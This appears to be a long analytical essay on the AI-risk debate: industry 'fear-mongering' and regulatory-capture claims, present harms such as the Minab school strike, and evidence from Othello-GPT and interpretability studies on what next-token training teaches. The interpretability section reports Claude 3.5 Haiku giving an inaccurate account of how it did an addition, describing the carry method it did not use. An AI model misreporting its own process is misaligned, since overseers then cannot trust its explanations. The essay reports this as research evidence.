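Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comes closest to alleging a plot. His article for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, begins with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They met to discuss possible government action on new evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries copied them. In a March 2026 court case, for example, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak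 to blame the companies' products for addiction.

Even the nuclear industry, he says, which had real catastrophes to discuss, always played them down. AI executives, in his account, instead draw attention to enormous future harms, which makes discrimination and fake images look small, and they suggest that only the makers of the technology can control it.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed the open letter calling for a pause, which Kayser-Bril says none of them obeyed. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law about harms such as discrimination. That September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated words from the extinction statement and, seconds later,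 praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he says, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. He also accuses Musk of having used the same trick before, by promoting the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to stop a high-speed railway in California.

This version does require executives to have been insincere, or at least to have repeated the warnings because they were useful. Kayser-Bril thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in a secret meeting. Internal discussions of the tactic, like those historians found in the tobacco companies' files, would support this, but he cites none. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, between the earlier documents he cites and von der Leyen's speech, could have changed officials' minds without any help from executives.

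Yampolskiy used tobacco to make the opposite prediction, so critics can use the comparison to condemn a company either for denying a risk or for announcing one. The nuclear example is also a problem for Kayser-Bril, because if frightening the public were good for business, the nuclear industry might have tried it too, unless AI is different in some way. Newport's truck example suggests a possible difference, but AlgorithmWatch's argument is about diverting regulators, and reactor companies also had regulators to divert.

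### The model OpenAI held back

Critics often cite GPT-2 as a precedent. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced the model on 14 February 2019 and said the company would publish only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It did not mention extinction. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. The announcement ended by inviting people excited about "cutting-edge language models" to apply for jobs.

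*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the next day, records the complaint of many language researchers that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI could only be withholding it to get media attention. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind the model, estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. A foreign government planning to influence an election could easily afford that, but the people defending against it often could not. On the other hand, a delay would give everyone time to prepare, as when computer security researchers report a flaw before publishing it. He concluded that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

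OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. When it published the full version nine months after the announcement, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its partners had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but that readers rated its text only slightly more credible than the next smaller version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). According to Olson, the only result was that people became more curious about OpenAI. She brought the episode up in April 2026 because Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos, which it said could find flaws in a wide range of software. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

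OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back made headlines, and the company later released the model quietly, with no disaster. A publicity stunt would be expected to go this way, but so, most of the time, would a sincere delay by a cautious company unsure how people would misuse a new tool. The episode is therefore poor evidence about motive. It is good evidence that withholding a model attracts attention and that OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2, at least over nine months, but it cannot show that a model with different abilities is safe. Olson herself wrote that the Mythos warnings were difficult to judge without insight into the model.

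### Rules that suit the large companies

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a conservative column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier. In AI, rules would favor large firms by being expensive to follow. If every developer had to pay $5 million for a safety audit, a company with billions in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close. The column contrasts this with product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its product does, so its costs grow with its business.

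Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the free-market version of this argument in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He used an idea economists take from Prohibition, when the United States banned alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling illegal drink. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which came out of reformers' efforts to deal with "too big to fail" banks after the 2008 financial crisis. He says the big banks turned the law to their own advantage and grew much larger.

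Andreessen says the argument works even when the Baptists are sincere, and even when they are right. So a person could be convinced that AI may cause a catastrophe and still oppose a particular law because it would protect OpenAI from competitors. Andreessen himself, though, thinks the idea of AI deciding to kill people is a category error. His firm invests in start-ups, so it would benefit from lighter rules.

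David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuses the AI companies of bad faith. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports his charge that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture" by frightening people. In September 2026, after Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed, Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the field, so they can slow down without anyone's permission. If they do not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Townhall, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

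So far the companies have not clearly passed. That month, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that none of them had named a model it would delay, although Anthropic had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Vice President Vance said the requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day in early December, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

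But a company that sincerely feared a race would also hesitate to slow down alone, because its rival would take the lead, and an agreement between the two might break antitrust law. Sacks says the companies should stop pretending that antitrust law stands in their way. He also says that slowing down would be good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits. That weakens his test, because he can then give a selfish explanation whether or not they slow down. A better test is which rules they support. If they are seeking regulatory capture, they should favour audits and licences, which cost a large firm relatively little, and resist liability. Townhall notes that Amodei asked for audits in his September essay and did not mention liability, which is consistent with capture, although one essay is limited evidence.

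Critics on the left expect the warnings to lead to weak regulation. The Indian Express column reads the 2023 pause letter as a request that governments defer to the industry's experts and let it regulate itself. Kayser-Bril's account also ends with voluntary rules and a weaker law. Andreessen and Townhall fear instead that the companies will get strict rules that only they can afford. These predictions conflict, and a critic who accepts either outcome as proof of capture makes the charge impossible to refute. Testing it requires saying beforehand which rules would benefit which firms, then checking what the firms asked for.

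## The case that present harms should come first

In June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement, the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, because it attracts investment and weakens the arguments for regulation. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes these lines and replies that a disaster on this scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely. He also asks why people cannot care about both kinds of risk.

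The editors' complaint contains three claims. The moral claim is that present harms matter more than possible future ones. The strategic claim is that present harms should get the next hour of a lawmaker's time or the next dollar of a research budget. The causal claim, or distraction hypothesis, is that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harms.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A health minister might believe that a new pandemic would be far worse than this winter's flu, yet spend her next million on flu vaccines because she knows they work. Her reason for putting flu first is strategic, and she doesn't think it matters more. If the money for pandemics comes from a separate fund, talking about them may also take nothing away from flu patients. Most people who raise the objection about AI make all three claims, but the arguments for them are not equally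 strong.

### People who are suffering now

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna list harms that AI tools were already causing, including wrongful arrests, fake pornography of real people, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Programs that manage workers deprive them of wages they are owed. Contractors do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data to keep chatbots from producing the worst material. Some employers lay people off and rehire them at lower pay to correct a machine's output.

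The moral argument from a list like this has three premises. The first is that AI systems are harming people now. The second is that these people are real and often identifiable, while nobody can point to a victim of superintelligence. The third is that someone who is suffering has a stronger claim to help than someone who might suffer in a scenario that may never happen.

Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at the RAND Corporation, offers some support for the last premise. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, quotes his view that forecasts of extinction look like measurements but are closer to prophecies, because each relies on untestable assumptions about how everyone would die. He and his colleagues had studied three possible routes to extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and manipulation of the climate. They could not rule extinction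 out, but every route required human action and presented serious obstacles to anyone attempting it.

Still, the contrast between real and imaginary victims is less sharp than it looks. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. If he is even roughly right, the possible victims are alive today and include the people AI is already harming. Their deaths would be just as bad as those of victims we can already identify, so the disagreement is then about how likely the catastrophe is.

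### People with little power

Timnit Gebru, a co-author of the stochastic parrots paper, told the journalist Gil Duran (2026), in *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, that in 2015 she asked Elon Musk why he worried about AI when she saw climate change as the existential risk. By her account, he answered that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. By that test, something could ruin millions of lives and still not count as an existential risk. Gebru thinks billionaires worry about the end of the world because they are so privileged that they cannot imagine anything else hurting them.

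Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues the same point on grounds of fairness. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that other people's injuries "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person".

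Present harms fall mostly on people with little power, whom institutions already tend to ignore. Her argument combines these facts with the principle that help should go first to people whom others have neglected. This is a good reason not to require that a harm threaten extinction before the public worries about it. It is a weaker reason to think that extinction matters less, since people with little power would die too, and hardly any of them have had a say in whether companies take the risk.

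People also disagree about causes. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares texts by people who warn of extinction, people who want AI to develop faster, and scholars who study present harms. The scholars trace those harms to systemic inequality. If they are right, solving misalignment would not reduce the harms much. A program that screens tenants might do exactly what its makers and the landlord intended and still turn away Black families more often than white ones.

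### Problems that someone can fix

The strategic claim requires only that work on present harms should achieve more, not that those harms matter more. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the day the extinction statement appeared.

They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They believed most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would take a scientific advance that nobody could predict. Governments can reduce present harms without waiting for such an advance, so they concluded that those harms should come first. They also asked why the company heads who had signed were not shutting down their data centres and handing everything to governments, if those executives thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone.

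There is also usually someone to hold responsible for a present harm. Suppose the police arrest the wrong man because a face-recognition program matched his photograph. He can complain about the officer, sue the force, and ask why it bought the program. The force can also test a remedy, which nobody can do for harms from a superintelligence. For example, it could require independent evidence before every arrest and compare the number of wrongful arrests before and after.

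Researchers have tested some remedies for future risks, though, such as telling models to comply with a shutdown, but they can't test whether such an instruction would work on a far more capable system.

Anyone who repeats the argument now has to defend its premise that the danger is distant, which is weaker than it was. By September 2026 AI had advanced a great deal, and some researchers inside the companies were talking about a decade or less. But Lazar and colleagues made two other arguments that do not depend on that premise. They argued that a malicious or reckless person using AI will be able to do whatever people fear from a rogue AI before a rogue AI can. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it will not do the hard work of handling the AI it has. An agency that inspects hiring software today would at least have trained staff and legal powers when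 something more dangerous arrived.

### Who gains authority

Several critics think talk of future danger changes who gets to make decisions. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that it turns the heads of AI companies into "humanity's reluctant guardians". If the main danger is a machine that does not exist yet, the people trying to build it seem to know the most about it, so governments ask them what to do. A warehouse worker who has a program tracking her every movement knows a lot about that program but nothing special about superintelligence, so her knowledge counts for less.

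Gebru thinks the warnings contain a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects this message with the defence contracts the companies want and their plans to sell shares to the public. She has a similar complaint about treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, a report on her CNN interview, she says this draws attention away from discrimination, opaque decisions and the concentration of power. It can also take decisions about AI out of public debate, but she wants citizens to help decide which systems companies should build and who should answer for them.

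Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, applies this argument to regulation. Prospect quotes his warning that if governments write rules around a "future fantasy", they "lose sight of where the real power lies" and give up on governing the technology they already have.

As evidence, O'Sullivan cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, but put its strongest duties on the makers of very large models. Those firms had to share technical information with the government and show that their models stayed within safety limits. The order shows where officials' attention went, but it is a poor example of companies gaining power, because a duty to hand over information takes some authority away from them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

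Matthew Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, extends the argument to politicians who dislike the industry. He thinks that anyone who accepts that AI is about to transform the world has agreed to debate on the companies' terms. His example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing US senator, who has warned of both mass unemployment and superintelligence. Yet Sanders also supports a moratorium on building data centres, which seems unlikely to suit the companies. Believing that a technology is powerful can lead people to restrain its makers as well as to defer to them.

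The distraction hypothesis needs separate evidence. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that whatever executives believe, their talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid discussing known harms. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because they came as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) summarises a BBC article in which critics, including Bender, accuse the companies of drawing attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

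Even some people who fear large disasters make a version of this complaint. Talking Points Memo's *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse* calls the argument about extinction a "grandiose distraction" from catastrophes short of extinction. All of these critics give reasons why a distraction would be useful to companies, or why it seems to be happening. Showing that it does happen requires measuring what people pay attention to, which some researchers have tried to do in experiments.

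### Five recent cases

In most of the well-known cases from 2025 and 2026, the damage is clearer than AI's share of the blame. The deadliest came on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) had put the number of dead at 175 or more.

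The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the military area by about 2017, and a football field the following year. In 2019 an American analyst recorded some of these changes in a separate system, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. American planners were using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help choose targets. Maven did not flag the outdated listing, and officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had trusted it too much and expected it to flag outdated intelligence.

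Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), calls AI "directly responsible" for mass loss of life in war and gives the Minab school strike as his most recent example. His claim goes further than the evidence supports. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting establishes that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. The New York Times (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

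The inquiry also found causes that had little to do with software. The military had cut its civilian-protection staff, and the government's order for an overwhelming assault left less time to check targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Old records can also cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed outdated maps. In Minab, Maven seems to have sped up targeting and given people a reason to check less, a problem known as automation bias.

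The Minab strike is a difficult case for the argument that someone can be held to account for present harms. The victims are known and the possible culprits are few, but no one has been. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the inquiry's findings. A UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but its report is not binding.

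Marcetic also describes a near miss reported by CNN. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at a US special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war", although no shots were fired and we cannot know what China would have done. A chatbot does not need to be advanced to make such a mistake, but a war between two nuclear powers could kill a very large number of people. Marcetic himself says it could threaten human survival, so the line between present harms and existential risk is not always clear.

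Pollution from data centres fits the critics' argument better, because the company and its neighbours are easy to identify. O'Sullivan writes that Musk's AI company has released 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other dangerous pollutants, such as formaldehyde, into the air of Boxtown, a largely Black, working-class part of Memphis. He does not say over what period, so the figure is hard to compare with emissions from other sources. But officials can measure emissions and order a company to reduce them without settling the argument about what AI understands.

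The evidence about students is weaker. Marcetic reports that 95 percent of American college students now get AI to write essays or do other assignments for them. But the article he links to is about students who use AI "with assignments", which could also mean asking a chatbot to explain a difficult chapter. He adds that graduates are leaving university with worse memories and less ability to think critically. Teachers have good reason to worry about that, but to show that AI is the cause, researchers would need to compare similar students who used AI differently.

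Critics who put present harms first disagree about whether AI is destroying jobs. The Los Angeles Times column lists job losses among the real harms that talk of extinction hides. Scherer considers fears of mass job loss as speculative as fears of extinction. He says AI has not measurably raised productivity across the economy, so employers have no reason to need fewer people. He also says many companies blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. Still, he thinks workers are suffering, because employers use the threat of replacement to make them accept lower pay and harder work. Sanders warned that AI could replace 97 million jobs in ten years, based on an estimate his staff got from ChatGPT.

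Part of Scherer's evidence is out of date. He cites a 2025 study in which AI made programmers 19 percent slower, though they believed it had made them about that much faster. The tools have improved greatly since then. The study is still a reason not to rely on what people say about their own productivity, but we can't use it to judge whether today's systems are replacing programmers.

Scherer thinks the greatest danger to jobs is a financial crash. He writes that big technology companies expect to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, and are borrowing more and more of it. The eight most valuable American companies, all heavily invested in AI, make up nearly 40 percent of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. If investors lose confidence, people who have never used a chatbot could lose their savings or their jobs. That crash has not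 happened, so Scherer, like people concerned about advanced AI, is asking governments to act on a forecast.

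## What a system must learn in order to predict the next word

Developers train language models to predict the next token, and the autocomplete objection draws a conclusion from this about what the models can do. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what a network must learn to predict text well. Part of the answer comes from the arithmetic of training, and the rest from experiments on trained networks.

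### What pretraining rewards

At each point in a text, the training software looks up the probability *p* that the network gave to the token that actually came next, and charges a cost of −log *p*, where log is the natural logarithm. If the network gave that token a probability of 0.6, the cost is 0.51. At 0.99 the cost is only 0.01, but at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The average cost over a text of *N* tokens is the loss:

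loss = −(1/*N*) × [log *p*(1) + log *p*(2) + … + log *p*(*N*)]

Each *p* is the probability the network assigns to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the weights to minimize the loss. The formula has no term for meaning or truth, and it doesn't specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities.

Suppose a text contains "17 x 24 =" and the next token is "408" (treating the answer as one token for simplicity). The cost depends on how much the network can work out, assuming that it spreads its probability evenly over the answers it can't rule out:

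| What the network can work out | Answers left | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The answer has three digits | 900 | 6.8 |
| It also ends in 8, because 7 x 4 = 28 | 90 | 4.5 |
| It also lies between 380 and 430 | 5 | 1.6 |
| The exact product | 1 | 0 |

A large network could also reduce its loss to zero on two-digit multiplication by memorising every product, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. But there are 810 billion pairs of six-digit numbers, and very few of their products appear in any text. To keep its loss low on multiplications that were not in its training text, a network needs some way of computing them.

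This does not show that any particular network has learned to multiply. Arithmetic makes up a tiny part of ordinary text, so a network can do it badly and still have a low average loss. The table also shows that most of the improvement comes from rules of thumb, before the network can do the whole calculation. Pretraining can reward calculation, but it also rewards shortcuts, and only examining the network can show which it has learned.

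### What changes after pretraining

In reinforcement learning, a common objective is to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × average of log(new probability ÷ earlier probability)

Both averages are over answers the new model writes. The second measures how far the model has drifted from the version developers started with, and β sets how much the drift counts. Without a penalty like this, a model may start producing strange text that happens to earn a high score, though some developers omit the penalty.

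For example, suppose the earlier model gets a problem right 10 percent of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 while a wrong one earns 0. The best model under this formula multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by *e* to the power of (reward ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to one. If β is 0.2, the new model will be right about 94 percent of the time. If β is 1, the penalty is heavier and the new model will be right about 23 percent of the time.

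The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its training target is no longer text that someone has already written. If a model writes a new program that passes its tests, training makes all the program's tokens more probable. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that models that write out their reasoning also work one token at a time. Training produces this written reasoning by rewarding it, without adding a new mechanism. The reasoning is useful because the model can read its own intermediate results when it computes the next token.

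Reinforcement learning may also reward looking ahead more than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the correct one, so a model that favours "a" where the text has "an" never has to continue from its mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from the text it has written, including any mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this gives a model more reason to plan, although they did not test the idea.

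### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that next-token training can produce more than word statistics comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A square can change hands many times, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which squares.

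In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves from the board game Othello. The network started with random weights and was given neither a board nor the rules. Its only task was to predict the next move from a vocabulary of 60 squares. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. To check for memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

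They then probed the network. A probe is a small program trained to extract some fact from a network's activations, the numbers that its units produce as it runs. These probes were trained to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer they were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes of an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the network used this internal board, Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. The network's predictions then fit the altered position, with an average of 0.12 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, which the network could not have memorised.

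*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, raises the possibility that these probes, which were small neural networks themselves, worked out the board from a record of the moves. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), largely resolved this doubt. Simpler probes, which only add up weighted activations, had failed when they looked for black and white discs, but succeeded when they looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The model had represented the board in a simple form, which researchers had missed because they used the wrong labels.

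In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* made the test harder. A method that ignored the rule about changing colours could still get many squares right, so high accuracy alone might be weak evidence. The simple probe was 99 percent accurate and closed 92 percent of the gap between that method's score and a perfect one. This is strong evidence that the network keeps track of the changes.

Other results are more mixed. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on Othello games. When trained on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 percent of the time, but the error rate rose to between 3 and 6 percent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. For models trained on the much smaller collection of real championship games, the two-move error rate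 was between 22 and 37 percent.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the original network "largely follows the rules", although the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching 7.1 percent at the 58th move. The paper also describes a more damaging experiment by Keyon Vafa and others on a network trained on championship games. That network would predict a move after one opening but reject the same move after another opening that led to an identical board. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network can therefore score well on legal moves without having a consistent internal model of the board. The original network probably had to learn something more general, because its random training games contained no expert habits to copy.

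People who argue about whether this is a "world model" often mean different things by the term. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. The original Othello-GPT has a world model in that sense. A stricter definition, from reinforcement learning, requires a model that predicts how the world will change. A system could use such a model to try out moves in advance, but the probing experiments do not show that Othello-GPT can do this.

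The experiments also leave open whether the network understands anything. Yuan and Søgaard present their results as a counterexample to Bender and Koller, but Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires a speaker's intent, and a list of random moves has none. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello work to show that language models build world models and, with qualifications, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses his view and accepts that the network has learned to represent the board and uses this to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model does not establish a broader kind of understanding. The Othello result does count against a more specific claim in the stochastic parrots paper, that a language model's text has no basis in any model of the world. At least one small network trained only on sequences does base its output on such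 a model, although the model covers only a 64-square board.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where the planets would be before Newton explained why. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the laws that explain them. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a network to predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

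They then trained it a little further on a new task, reporting the gravitational force on each planet. That force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, so a network that had learned Newton's law should pick up the task easily. This network's answers were poor, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fit them, they found a different absurd law for each group of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses and positions.

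Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. The networks they trained to draw the board often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to choose the next move. They connect this with earlier findings that networks trained on Othello or arithmetic relied on "bags of heuristics", collections of narrow rules that together usually give the right answer.

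This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not prove a network has found the underlying law. The result makes sense, because learning about forces would barely lower the loss of a network that already predicts orbits almost perfectly. But the orbit network was small and was trained only on orbits, so the result does not show that a model trained on physics textbooks and then rewarded for solving physics problems would also fail to learn the law.

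Relying on many narrow rules is also a way of computing. Othello-GPT has eight layers, and each prediction passes through them once, so the model cannot replay a 50-move game one move at a time. Applying many narrow rules in parallel may be close to the best it can do. The strength of the autocomplete objection depends on how widely the rules apply. Researchers can test this with problems where the narrow rules and the general method give different answers, as Vafa and colleagues did with forces.

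### Rhymes and sums in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Othello-GPT is a toy model, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial system, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in a network like this usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable concept. They traced how these features influenced one another as the model produced an answer. Then they strengthened or suppressed the features in the real model and checked whether the answer changed as expected.

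In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the model used the state as an intermediate step, alongside a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

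The rhyme experiment tested how far ahead a model looks. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to write most of the line and then look for a rhyme, as a system that only considers the next word could do. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break changed both the ending and the words leading up to it. The researchers also injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and 70 percent of the lines ended with the injected word. For instance, injecting "green" after a first line about moonlight produced a line about a meadow.

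They also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the answer was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and together these gave 95. As in the middle rows of the multiplication table above, each path narrows down the possibilities and neither gives the answer alone. The same 6-and-9 features were active when the model completed an astronomical table and when it calculated the year of a journal article from its volume number, which memorising "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain.

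When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn this method, but the network had used a different one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* defends such answers by comparing them to the explanations of people, who cannot observe their own neurons either. The comparison is fair, but the example still shows that a model's account of its own method is poor evidence of what it did.

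Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they published the successes. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems. The substitute network copies the original imperfectly, and outsiders could not repeat the work because Claude's weights are private. The experiments show that a next-token predictor can prepare a word well before writing it, but not how often it does so.

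### Looking for the same plan in other models

In 2026 several teams looked for similar planning in models whose weights are public. Hanna and Ameisen counted a model as planning only if it had an internal representation of a later word that both caused it to write that word and shaped the words in between. Their simplest test was to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", the model must already represent "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models they tested, the smallest always chose "a", and the smallest to choose "an" reliably had 14 billion weights. When they suppressed the features for "accountant" and similar words, that model did worse.

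In couplets, which were harder, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the final rhyme about 40 percent of the time in the larger Qwen models. But the rest of the new line suited the new rhyme no better than the old line had. These models seemed to store the rhyme sound and select a matching word near the end of the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, showed that a probe alone can be misleading. In the largest models from three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. To test whether the models used this information, they replaced those activations with activations from a poem with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme in up to 63 percent of attempts in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in the other models, because they kept using the last word of the first line. Size alone does not explain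 the difference, since one of those models was a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, could not reproduce the Claude result in four small models. Swapping everything at the line break switched the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he swapped nothing. He calls this a boundary condition, not a refutation, because the models were far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and his tools could have missed a plan. *What's the plan?* (2026), the most positive of the new studies, covered 23 open models. Steering the activations changed both the rhymes and the words leading up to them in every model family tested.

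These studies reach different results partly because some examined the line break and others the last word before it. They suggest that many models carry information about a rhyme forward, but that fewer choose a particular word and write towards it. The best evidence for the second ability still comes from Anthropic's study of its own model. The next step is for outside researchers to repeat the whole experiment on a large open model, using a random sample of poems and stating in advance what they expect each change to do.

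### Puzzles that grow until the model fails

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple looked for the point at which models fail by comparing models that write out long reasoning with similar models that do not. They used puzzles whose size they could adjust, such as moving a stack of disks between pegs. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both scored zero. The researchers concluded that the extra reasoning delays this failure but that both kinds of model have the same fundamental limitations.

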